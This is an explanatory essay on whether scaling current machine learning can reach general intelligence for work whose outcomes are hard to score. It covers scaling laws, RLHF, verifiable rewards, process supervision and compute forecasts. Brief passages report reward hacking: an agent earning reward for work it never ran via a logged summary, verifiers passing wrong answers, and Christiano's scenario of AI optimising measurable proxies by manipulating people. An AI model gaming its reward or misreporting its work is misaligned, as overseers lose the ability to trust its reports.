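# Can scaling current machine learning reach general intelligence when good outcomes are hard to measure?

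## How models are trained and what an outcome measure is

Large language models are computer programs that learn patterns from huge collections of text, and now also from images, code and practice at tasks. Companies have improved them largely by scaling, which means using more computation, more data and larger models, both in training and while a model works on an answer. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do the full range of human cognitive work, though people define that range differently. Part of the long-running dispute over whether scaling leads to AGI is about how to score a model's work. Every widely used training method needs a number for how well the model did, but nobody has a good number for a lot of skilled work.

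Two tasks that a model can attempt illustrate the difficulty of measuring outcomes. One is to fix a program that comes with a full test suite, which is a set of small programs that run the code and compare its output with the correct output. The other is to write a five-year strategy for a company.

### Pretraining and the scaling law

Training starts with a network of adjustable numbers, the model's parameters. In the first stage, pretraining, developers feed the network text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position it outputs a probability for every possible next token. The model's score, called the loss, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly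 to lower the loss.

Nobody has to grade the model's predictions during pretraining, because the document itself contains the correct answers. Developers can therefore compute the loss on an old strategy memo as easily as on an old bug fix. In both cases, the loss measures how well the model predicts the text and doesn't depend on whether the company later prospered.

The loss falls with scale in a regular way, which researchers call a scaling law:

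L(C) = L0 + a·C^(−b)

C is the computation spent on training, and a and b are positive constants that researchers fit to experiments. L0 is a floor that no amount of computation gets below; *Fast and Simplex* (2025) equates it with the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect predictor. The formula follows from a fuller one, which Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give as the most widely used form. With N parameters and D tokens of data, it reads:

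L(N, D) = L0 + A/N^α + B/D^β

Computation (C) is roughly proportional to model size (N) times the amount of data (D), so a developer with a fixed budget can increase one only by reducing the other. With the best split, both terms shrink in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), and that exponent is the b of the simpler law.

In practice b is small. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates it at about 0.054, using a version of the law without a floor. At that value, ten times the computation lowers the loss by about 12%, and halving the loss would take nearly 400,000 times the computation. The law has been observed but not proved. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats it as a local empirical model because different experimental regimes give different slopes. Finding the law also takes care. When Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted it to small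 models, 16 combinations of training settings per model size were too few for a reliable curve, while 256 gave an accurate one.

The scaling law predicts loss, but not how useful a model will be at a given task. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined 46 tests from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On the other 28, performance jumped suddenly, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse. They also found that changing the text used to measure loss could reverse which of two training datasets looked better. They acknowledge that better techniques may reduce some of this unpredictability.

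*Small-Scale Experiments* relies on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data to the same loss end up with the same capabilities, whatever their size or architecture. A lower loss on fixed data is therefore decent evidence of a more capable model. But a developer can't tell from the loss which abilities have improved, or whether the strategy memos are any better.

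### Reinforcement learning from people and from checkers

A pretrained model continues text. Developers use reinforcement learning to get useful answers and actions from it. The model makes attempts, a person or program scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two answers to the same request. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the standard assumption is that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))), so an answer that scores one point higher has a 73% chance of being preferred. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original language model.

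RLHF trains a model to increase predicted human approval, which can be estimated for anything people can compare, including strategies. But a rater who spends twenty minutes on a strategy memo can judge only whether it looks sound, and the reward model is not trained on how the company fares five years later.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the rater with a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists where this works: mathematics, code with unit tests, formal proofs, factual questions that can be checked against a database, and games that end in a win or a loss. For the broken program, the verifier runs the test suite and returns 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

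A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization, has the model attempt the same problem several times and scores each attempt by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. If two attempts out of eight pass, the average is 0.25, and in the simplest version each pass earns +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this failure as critical. The main difficulty in RLHF is estimating what people want from noisy comparisons, whereas in RLVR, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), it is finding rare successes among a vast number of possible answers. The same work says that even a verifiable reward usually captures a narrow notion of quality, and that RLHF will probably remain necessary for subjective tasks.

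Sources disagree somewhat about how far developers can trust a verifier. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes the key advantage of RLVR as having no learned reward model that can go wrong, so the remaining failure is an answer that passes the check without being correct. That failure can be serious. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives conditions under which reward rises while correctness falls, and shows that what developers observe during training is generally not enough to detect the errors. It proposes auditing some answers separately. Even a full test suite, which is about the best verifier available in ordinary work, is still a proxy for a correct program, meaning a measurable stand-in for what people want.

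### What "current methods" includes in late 2026

"Current machine learning" now means much more than next-token prediction. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes current training as pretraining on human-made data, followed by several rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, after which the parameters stay fixed. Over about a year, the later stages, often built from synthetic reinforcement-learning tasks and carefully selected data, have started to match and overtake pretraining in computation. Developers then extend the finished model's abilities while it is in use by having it reason at length before answering, sample many attempts, look up documents, use software tools, and run as an agent inside other software. Scaling can mean devoting more resources to any of these stages or methods.

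The shift towards reinforcement learning matters for the title question because reinforcement learning, which now takes up much of the computation, needs somebody to supply a score for each kind of task. Pretraining doesn't need this, since its score can be computed automatically for any text.

Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that the current recipe won't reach human-level AGI. They say the missing pieces include continual learning (learning from experience after training ends), longer working memory and robust decisions in interactive settings. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave a similar list in April 2026: continuous learning, memory and reliable reasoning (Tom's Guide, *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, 2026). His list doesn't include a shortage of scores, which Genewein and colleagues do consider a possible obstacle, though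 to progress beyond AGI.

They also class the missing pieces as evolutions of the current approach, and reserve the term "paradigm shift" for changes such as completely new architectures. People who agree on the facts can still give different answers because they draw that line in different places. Two people might expect the same system in the same year, but one would say that scaling had reached general intelligence, while the other would say it had not, because they count continual learning as a new invention.

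### The two jobs of an outcome measure

An outcome measure is a score for how good the result of a piece of work is. People use these scores to provide a training signal and to check whether a system has improved. Arguments about scaling often conflate the two uses, although a missing measure causes different problems for each.

Scoring has to be fast and cheap, because a model may make a very large number of attempts during training. Even small scoring errors matter, because training pushes the model towards whatever scores well, including answers that score well by mistake. Without a usable measure, developers cannot train on the task directly. They have to train on a proxy or hope for transfer, where practice on other tasks also improves this one.

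Finding out whether a system has improved takes far fewer scores than training it, so each score can be slow and expensive to produce. A panel of experienced executives could grade 200 strategy memos in a month, which is too few for a large training run but enough for a test. Without such a test, a model may get better at strategy without anyone being able to show it, or may stop improving while its developers believe it is still getting better. The lack of a test is therefore not evidence that progress has stalled, as flat scores on a test would be. It also hinders progress indirectly, because developers who can't tell which of two training recipes produces better strategies can't choose the better one.

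The two pieces of work sit near opposite ends of the range:

| | Program with a full test suite | Five-year company strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Usually seconds or minutes | Five years for the real result; hours for an expert's opinion |
| Cost | A little computing, once someone has written the tests | A company's actual course, or hours of expert time for each memo |
| Noise | Low: the same code nearly always gets the same result | High: rivals, interest rates and luck all move the result, and nobody sees how another plan would have done |
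| Agreement among judges | Nearly complete on whether the tests pass | Weak beforehand, and often weak afterwards |

Some of the difference in how easily results can be checked comes from work that people do in advance. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei points out that once code has tests with ample coverage, each later check is quick, even where reading the code would be tedious. He contrasts this with a new diet, which takes a moment to propose and years to verify. Similarly, no advance work can make the company's fifth-year results available sooner.

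The sample sizes needed to compare models make the problem worse. Detecting an improvement in success rate from 60% to 65% takes about 1,500 scored attempts from each model by the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference). Running that many attempts is routine for bug fixes. For business strategies judged by their results, it would take 3,000 companies and five years, by which time both models would be long obsolete. In practice, people therefore use proxies such as expert grades, written marking criteria or first-year sales, which are available sooner but measure something other than what the company wanted.

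Writing software and devising a strategy both have parts that are easy to check and parts that are hard to check. Much real software has no full test suite, and code that passes its tests can still be hard to maintain. A strategy contains arithmetic and factual claims that a computer can check.

### What counts as general intelligence

By September 2026, executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had claimed that AGI was already here, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had called such claims premature, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. They disagree partly because AGI has several definitions, which differ in how much hard-to-check work they include.

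Legg defines "minimal AGI" as an agent that can "at least do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do", in a podcast quoted in StationLM's *Google DeepMind*. His "full AGI" can also achieve exceptional feats, such as creating new scientific theories and symphonies. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI* describes the proposed test for minimal AGI. The system must pass all the typical human tasks, and then teams of people with full access to it must search for months without finding a weak point.

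Missing outcome measures matter least under this definition. Most people can't write a good five-year strategy for a company, so the system may not have to either. For typical tasks, we can have people do the same tasks and compare the results. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose roughly this in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They would test a system on ten cognitive faculties, from perception to social cognition, and see where it ranks in a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. But they find large gaps in the existing tests for learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking).

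Hassabis sets a much higher standard for general intelligence. In an interview with Kantrowitz (2026), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, he said a system should exhibit "all the cognitive capabilities humans can", and stressed the word "all". It should be able to come up with a breakthrough conjecture rather than only solve one, or create a theory on the level of general relativity or a new genre of art. Hassabis would also add physical skill.

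This is close to Legg's full AGI, and the lack of a measure is the biggest problem here. Burnell and colleagues note that the quality of a creative work is "highly subjective and domain specific", especially when its features are entirely new. Hassabis has suggested an "Einstein test" as one way around this, as The Asia Business Daily reported in *DeepMind CEO* (2026). Researchers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity. The test works because we already know the answer. It could show that a system had the ability, but it would make a poor training signal because there are few such episodes to practise on.

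A third definition is economic. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) records it as the ability to do "most economically valuable work" at or above human level. Because the definition requires only "most" such work, a system could be poor at strategy, management and choosing what to research and still qualify, provided that enough of the economy's other cognitive work is checkable or similar to work that is. Someone can therefore believe without contradiction that scaling will reach minimal AGI, may reach the economic kind, and will stall before the kind that Hassabis has in mind.

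## The argument that scaling stalls where outcomes cannot be measured, and the replies

The case for a stall has four steps:

1. Training makes a model better at whatever the training scores.
2. General intelligence includes skill at work that nobody can score quickly, cheaply and reliably, such as company strategy or choosing what to research.
3. Skill learned on scored work carries over to that other work too weakly to fill the gap.
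4. Scaling current methods will therefore stall short of general intelligence.

The conclusion follows if the other three claims are true, but hardly anybody defends all three. The best-known statements of the argument support one or two of its steps, and some of the people who wrote them still expect AI to become extremely powerful.

### What "stall" could mean

Some people who predict a stall think scaling cannot produce any skill at work that is hard to check. Others think models will improve at such work but level off below skilled people. Still others expect only that progress will be slower and more expensive than in mathematics or programming. Slower progress could still lead to general intelligence, unless the extra cost is more than anyone will pay.

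Progress that will eventually stall can look the same as slow, continuing progress for a long time. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that models fail at strategy tasks at a rate of 0.3 + 0.7·C^(−0.1), where C is computation as a multiple of some starting amount. That rate never drops below 30%, whereas a rate of C^(−0.065) keeps falling towards zero. Over a thousandfold increase in computation, the two rates stay within about 1.3 percentage points of each other, and a test with a few hundred graded strategies couldn't detect the difference. After a ten-billionfold increase, the rates are 37% and 22%. A few years of slow progress on hard-to-check work would therefore be consistent with either an eventual stall or continued improvement.

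*Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence*, a blog essay criticizing pretraining, comes closest to saying that scaling cannot work at all. A model trained to predict every recorded chess game learns to play well, but it also learns to play badly and to copy the fashions of each decade, because all of that helps it predict. Recorded games take up several gigabytes, while the chess program Stockfish fits into 3–4 megabytes, so the essay concludes that most of what the model learns is useless for winning. It argues that more computation lowers the loss without adding much useful skill, because "scaling laws measure the wrong objective".

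The essay also relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no learning algorithm beats all others across all possible problems. The neuroscientist Blake Richards has used the same theorem to argue against the possibility of an AI that can do everything. But in an interview quoted in Steven Byrnes's *Response to Blake Richards* (2022), he concedes that the problems people care about are a very different set from all possible problems. Useless patterns also don't stop a model from learning useful ones. The essay mentions that a model may play better chess when told to pretend to be the champion Magnus Carlsen. It also acknowledges that training works well wherever a reliable score exists, and companies now use much of their computation for such training. The essay makes a decent argument that pretraining is wasteful, but progress could still continue with more computation.

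Some people who build models take the possibility of a plateau seriously. In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) spoke to three of them in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. According to a Chinese report by 张, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, he asked what would be the most likely explanation if AI abilities had not exploded by 2036. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, said further progress might need a fundamentally new technique that existing models cannot invent. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra suggested that AI might excel on every benchmark and still not cope with the real world. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, pointed to models' poor judgement in research and engineering. But they were explaining a hypothetical failure, and Schulman thought AI might surpass top experts at all computer-based cognitive work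 in three or four years.

### Training improves what it scores

In July 2025 Wei proposed what he calls verifier's law: the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that help:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- checking a solution takes seconds
- many solutions can go through the check at once
- the result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution
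- it is easy to rank solutions from better to worse

A bug fix with a full test suite has the first four properties. It lacks the fifth, since a fix either passes or fails. But Wei notes that developers can average pass-or-fail results over many problems to get a graded score. A five-year company strategy, judged by its results, has none of the first four properties.

Wei's explanation is that a network learns most when it can take many training steps and each step provides a lot of information. His main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and improves on the best. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of side one. A computer can check any proposed packing immediately, so the system can try an enormous number of them. The skill also doesn't need to carry over to other problems, because people only wanted the solution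 to this one.

Verifier's law doesn't imply a stall. Wei says that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. A stall would also require AI to fail at the other tasks, which Wei doesn't claim. He expects a "jagged edge", with AI much smarter at verifiable tasks. His evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks proposed so far, but he also observes that nearly all popular benchmarks are easy to verify, because harder-to-verify ones would struggle to catch on. That record is therefore good evidence about easily verified tasks but almost no evidence about other tasks.

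Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a related point earlier, in *What failure looks like* (2019). Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob figure out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is harder to improve by trial and error, because no quick result shows which attempts succeeded. Christiano gives other pairs, such as reducing reported crimes and preventing crime. He expected machine learning to widen the gap between the two kinds of goal, since it can search through a huge number of strategies for whichever goal is measurable. People would improve their measures for a while, but eventually optimizing for those measures would no longer produce what people wanted. For example, companies would come to profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators instead of by serving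 customers.

Something similar already happens in training. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, describes how an agent can earn reward for work it never ran if the reward depends on a logged summary.

But Christiano wasn't predicting a stall either. In his scenario, AI becomes better at reasoning than people and ends up steering society towards goals that are easy to measure. A company might own such a system, able to devise a sound strategy, and still get memos that merely impress the board, because training rewarded approval. The memos would also be poor if the system lacked the ability, but a better reward or a better request could bring out an ability that is already there.

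The main objection to this step of the argument is that training models to predict the next token produced broad skill, even though that training never measured intelligence. The writer Gwern Branwen made this case in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), soon after OpenAI announced GPT-3. That model was 117 times the size of its predecessor and was trained only to predict the next word of internet text. Yet it could do arithmetic, translate and unscramble anagrams after seeing a few examples in its prompt. Branwen took this as support for the scaling hypothesis, the idea that simple units and learning algorithms produce intelligence when applied to varied experience on a large enough scale.

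*The Scaling Hypothesis* also proposes a mechanism by which learning to predict text could produce general abilities. Early in training, the parts of a network that memorise particular sums do well. But the internet contains too many sums to memorise, so those parts would have to keep growing, and a part that calculates eventually predicts better while taking up less room. Similarly, when the text contains many slightly different tasks, the network needs less room to learn a general way of picking up tasks from examples than to store each task separately.

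The earlier sceptical piece *larger language models may disappoint you* predicted that bigger models would get better at producing text that sounds like abstract reasoning but would remain weak at it compared with their other abilities, and that little would come of it. That now looks wrong. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) describes current models as capable of many long, complicated tasks without human oversight, and finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. But the forecast was about larger language models, and companies have since added a great deal of reinforcement learning, so the progress isn't due to pretraining alone. Transformer also reports that prominent doubters mainly blame the models' architecture or the way they learn, rather than a lack of ways to score outcomes.

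Next-token prediction trains a model to write what a document's author would have written, and most authors of strategy memos are not exceptional strategists. The training text includes some information about results, in news stories and company histories written years later, but the loss does not reward a model for writing a better plan than the one in the document.

Training therefore improves both what is scored and other abilities that help a model score well. In GPT-3, these other abilities were surprisingly broad, but it is still unclear whether they transfer to good strategy.

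### Much important work has no usable score

Patel thinks more tasks are hard to train on than verifier's law suggests. In June 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he argued that a task also has to be "grindable", meaning that developers can run many attempts in parallel in a simulator that behaves the same way each time and can restart from the same point. This is easy for programming, because a thousand agents can each get an identical copy of the code.

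Patel's example is computer use, meaning AI that operates ordinary websites and applications. It is easy to check the results, such as whether the right item was ordered, but progress has been slower than in programming and mathematics. His explanation is that developers can't send a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. They can build copies of common websites and applications, but so far this has taken a lot of human labour. He also mentions that models see less good visual material in pretraining and that video quickly fills their working memory. The example shows that checkable results aren't sufficient for fast progress, but it doesn't show how much of the delay comes from the shortage of copies to train on.

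Patel expects this particular obstacle to fall once AI can build the copies itself, and some of that work is already automatic. *UI-Mate* (2026) describes a system that generates computer-use tasks, each with a starting state E0, a finished state E* and a program R that inspects the computer and returns 1 or 0. Every task must satisfy

R(E0) = 0 and R(E*) = 1

Both conditions can hold even when R rewards the wrong outcome. For example, if the task is to order a blue mug and R checks only whether the shop has a new order, R also rewards an agent that orders a red mug. A second stage therefore tests each checking program against the instruction and repairs it.

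Patel's harder examples are building a business, winning court cases and helping a candidate win an election. Each attempt happens in the real world, may take years and changes the situation, so nobody can rerun it a thousand times with small variations to find out which action made the difference. Models need many attempts because, by his estimate, they learn from training data about a million times less efficiently than people do, and the larger that gap is, the more slow and scarce feedback holds them back.

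One reply is that people can build measures, as they do when they write tests for code. Wei adds that this sometimes helps only partly. A list of famous Dutch footballers speeds up checking answers to "name a Dutch soccer player", but some correct answers won't be on it. Similarly, a developer could collect old business plans and records of how the companies did, then train a model to predict from a plan whether the company succeeded. That would provide real outcomes without a five-year wait, but only for plans that somebody tried, in the conditions of the time.

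Preparation works when someone can say in advance what a good answer would look like. O'Neill distinguishes research with a clear target, which AI can optimise, from open-ended science, where nobody can specify the goal beforehand. According to 张, O'Neill's example is the origin of GPT. DeepMind was trying to solve intelligence through games, while Alec Radford at OpenAI chose to predict the next token in large amounts of text. No existing score would have led researchers from games to next-token prediction. Schulman likewise expects defining what people want to be the last part of the work that humans keep.

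Another approach is to score how someone does the work instead of how it turns out. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* argues for this in tasks such as long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research, where developers have no outcomes to train on. Engineers could expect the James Webb Space Telescope to work before they had seen it work, because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) proposes training AI on the same basis, by breaking a long task into short ones that each make sense on their own. To find out whether iron supplements would help someone, a system might search for studies, check whether each is relevant and randomised, discard those with a high risk of bias, and combine the rest. A person can quickly demonstrate or grade each step, even if nobody ever learns whether the supplements helped.

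*The spectrum* also compares ways to build an adviser on business decisions. A developer could train it on eventual returns, so that it picks actions that look good in hindsight. Or they could train it to imitate actions that a human supervisor approves in advance, after a thorough evaluation using AI tools. A mixed design would use approved actions, with a separate predictor of long-term results used to choose between those that look equally good.

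Under process supervision, the company in the running example no longer has to wait five years for a training signal, but the score is only as good as the supervisor's understanding. That may be enough for a literature review, because people know fairly well what makes a review reliable. They know much less about what makes a strategy work, so approving each step may mostly teach the system to follow accepted practice.

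Ought also concedes that the history of machine learning mostly favours training on outcomes. Researchers in vision and language processing started with structured systems, and systems trained end to end replaced them. Mathematics provides some evidence the other way. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) found that a reward model trained on the steps of a solution was much more reliable than one trained on final answers, but OpenAI did not know how far this would extend beyond mathematics. *Thoughts on process based supervision* notes that process-based supervision has also been called MONA ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval") since January 2025.

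A further reply is that some tasks look impossible to grade only because current attempts are so bad. In 2026 a researcher asked 12 models, released over three years, to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper on AI safety via debate. In the experiment, a small network acts as the judge and has to identify a handwritten digit from only six pixels. Two players take turns choosing which pixels to reveal, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, and each plans its moves with a search algorithm. Each model made three attempts at the reproduction. The researcher wrote down 14 requirements for a correct reproduction and counted how many each attempt met.

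GPT-3 got lost in the code, and GPT-4 Turbo filled the difficult parts with placeholders. OpenAI's o1 was the first to build a real search and debate, in one attempt out of three. The code from o3 looked mostly right but contained subtle mistakes, such as a missing minus sign on the liar's turns that made the two opponents cooperate. Most attempts by GPT-5 and its successors succeeded, including all three by GPT-5.6. Graded only as pass or fail, the ability would have seemed to appear suddenly with GPT-5, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. In 2023 the task might have seemed unsuitable for training with a verifier, because the earliest attempts were so far off that a checker would have had almost nothing to compare.

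This fits how reinforcement learning works, since a model learns nothing from a pass-or-fail problem when all its attempts fail. If each of eight attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^8. That is about 0.08% when p is one in ten thousand, 8% when it is one in a hundred and 57% when it is one in ten. In *Will scaling work?*, Patel (2023) has the optimist in an imagined debate argue that once a model succeeds 1% of the time, training can raise the rate to 10% and then 90%, and developers can move on to harder problems. A list of 14 requirements helps even earlier, because one failed attempt can meet more of them than another.

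The case is suggestive, but it involves one task and 36 attempts. The task was mostly coding, and a published paper already described the correct result, so it was possible to write the 14 requirements from the start. For a five-year strategy, people couldn't learn what the requirements should be from seeing better attempts. The reply works best for tasks where experts can recognise partial success, and such tasks probably become more common as models improve.

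The claim that much important work has no usable score therefore still holds, but for less work each year. Most of the work still without a score has results that depend on years of events outside a computer, or a goal that nobody can state in advance.

### Skill carries over too weakly

The argument depends mostly on how well skill transfers from work that can be scored to work that can't. If it transfers well, the lack of scores for strategy doesn't matter much. If it hardly transfers, the system will have a gap in its abilities for every kind of work without a usable score, and even a few such gaps would keep it from meeting the more demanding definitions of general intelligence.

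People are evidence that strong transfer is possible. Evolution selected their ancestors for surviving and reproducing in a world without companies, but people can learn company strategy. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, estimates in *Response to Blake Richards* that well over 90% of the human brain by volume runs algorithms that learn during a person's life. The rest includes the innate drives that set those algorithms' goals. None of these drives is specific to protein folding or factory design, yet people learn about both.

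Byrnes argues that general intelligence consists of figuring out what a problem needs and then building it. Richards had doubted that one system could predict protein structures, manage traffic, develop new materials and chat about visiting your grandmother. Byrnes replies that a system as general as a competent person would download AlphaFold, the protein-structure program, or read the literature and invent something like it. Folding proteins and directing traffic have little in common, but working out how to build a system for each takes many of the same skills. He imagines giving the mathematician John von Neumann a computing cluster, the relevant literature and 30 years for each problem.

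If that is right, a model might learn the shared skills on checkable tasks and then apply them to a company's strategy. But Byrnes is writing about brain-like algorithms that he expects researchers to build one day. The human example disproves the claim that no machine could acquire hard-to-measure skills without a score for each. It doesn't show that current training can produce those skills without such scores, especially if Patel is right about how much less efficiently models learn than people.

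AI companies are betting that scaling can reach general intelligence even when good outcomes are hard to measure. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, they expect training on millions of verifiable tasks in thousands of environments to give models a general ability to make progress on open-ended work despite errors and ambiguity. Inefficient training would then matter less, because it happens only once, and how fast the model learns within a session would matter more. Employees often need six months on the job to become productive. A model with a large enough working memory could hold that much experience and learn the job without any change to its parameters.

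Patel is sceptical but calls it an "open empirical question" whether this kind of training generalises that far. He asks whether such a model could improve on Lyndon Johnson's own judgement about how to win a Senate seat in Texas in 1948. He doubts it partly because Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, remarked that models may do worse on long inputs if developers trained them on shorter ones. If skill doesn't fully carry over from short work to long work of the same kind, it seems less likely to carry over from office tasks to building a company. The remark is weak evidence, and Patel admits that he may be reading too much into it.

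Others report that training in one area partly transfers to others. Chetan Rane is a product head at Scale AI, which supplies training data and environments to AI companies. He told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that some generalisation happens but that there are "fundamental limitations". Rane knows the work at first hand, but his company benefits if every new area needs its own environment. In small-scale experiments, *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that training on open-ended requests helped with mathematics and code more readily than training on mathematics and code helped with open-ended requests.

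The most direct test would start from one pretrained model and give copies of it increasing amounts of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks only. Experts would then grade each copy's strategies or research proposals without knowing which copy wrote them. If the grades didn't change, that would support the strongest form of the argument. Rising grades would show that the training transfers to tasks that are hard to check, and results from several large increases in training might eventually show whether the gains stop or continue slowly. Comparing released models is much less informative. Companies also train them on human preferences and written grading criteria, so a newer model may write better strategies because it was trained to write them.

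Testing models on newly invented games would take fewer resources. *Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence* predicts that models trained on next-token prediction will barely improve at unfamiliar games as complex as chess, even as their scores on ordinary benchmarks rise. A new game has a clear winner but is unlike anything in the training data, so a poor result would point to weak transfer rather than bad measurement. A good result would count against the prediction, but would not show whether the skill transfers to work without fixed rules.

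Computer use could provide an early answer, because developers are now training agents on copies of some websites and not others. If the agents become equally good on sites that nobody copied, developers may not need a simulator for every kind of work. If agents need a copy of each new site or application before they can use it well, it is hard to see how practice on checkable office tasks would prepare a model to run a company.

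## Calculations of what slow, sparse and imperfect feedback costs

If skill carries over only weakly from checkable work, developers have to train directly on hard-to-check work, where feedback may arrive late, contain little information or be wrong. Researchers have estimated how much each defect hinders training. Their calculations rest on strong assumptions, but they help show which obstacles more computation can overcome.

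### Slow feedback

Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate when anyone could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), she based the size of the required model mainly on the human brain and calculated the cost of training it as:

training computation = F × H × K·P^α

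F is the computation the model uses per "subjective second", the amount of work a person would do in a second (for text, reading about three tokens). P is the number of parameters, and K·P^α is the number of training samples the model needs. Cotra's central value for α is 0.8, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many samples.

H is the feedback horizon, which Cotra calls the effective horizon length. In a passage quoted in AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, she defines it as the average amount of data a model must process before it is clear whether a small change has made it better or worse. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives the examples of one second for a slot machine and perhaps ten years for starting a company.

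Cotra estimates the computation needed to train a model to learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She assumes that the model has 3 billion parameters and uses 10^11 arithmetic operations (FLOP) per subjective second, and that it takes an hour of play to tell how well the model is learning.

1. The number of samples is 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8, or about 6.5 × 10^10.
2. Each sample takes 3,600 seconds × 10^11 FLOP, or 3.6 × 10^14 FLOP.
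3. The total is about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which comes to roughly $200 million at the price she assumes for 2020.

(Her printed sum has 10^11 where the parameter count belongs, but her total is right for 3 billion.)

Since the formula is a product, the cost rises in proportion to the horizon. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so going from feedback every minute to every 30 days multiplies the cost by about 43,000. In the video-game example, the cost would rise from about $4 million to about $170 billion.

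For transformative AI, Cotra assumes a model that uses about 10^16 FLOP per subjective second and has about 3 × 10^14 parameters. She was least sure about the horizon, so she considered three cases:

| Case | Median horizon | Median training computation (FLOP) | Her probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 32 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Medium | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long | About 1 year | 10^38 | 15% |

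The other 35% goes to estimates based on a human lifetime, the genome or the whole of evolution, and to the possibility that none of these amounts would be enough. For comparison, training GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP.

Cotra treats the long case as a cautious default. She thinks a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. Researchers are unlikely to design such a learning method by hand, she thinks, so they would have to train a model until it became a good learner. Evolution did something similar, selecting among animals over whole lifetimes. If it takes months or years to find out which of two models learns better, each sample is that long.

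The delay this adds depends on how fast computation grows. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed every two to three years, the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years, and spending on the largest training run to double every two years after 2025. Together these rates multiply the effective computation available for that run by about 2.5 each year. At that pace, making up a factor of 43,000 takes about 12 years, and getting from the short case to the long one takes about 18. The delay gets much longer once spending reaches a ceiling, which Cotra put at 1% of a country's GDP. When Astral Codex Ten tried a ceiling of 0.1%, along with several other changes, the long case had a 40% chance of producing transformative AI by 2100.

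Actual growth has been much faster. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) puts it at a factor of 10.7 a year, mainly because algorithms improved by about 200% a year, where Cotra had expected about 30%. If that continued, a factor of 43,000 would take four and a half years to make up, and the full gap between the short and long horizons about seven. The same essay concludes that the choice of horizon hardly mattered, since the high and low estimates cancel out in the average. That is fair for Cotra's overall forecast, which gave a median of 2052 (she has since moved it earlier). But someone who is sure that general intelligence needs year-long feedback can't use the average, because their requirement is ten million times higher than in the short case.

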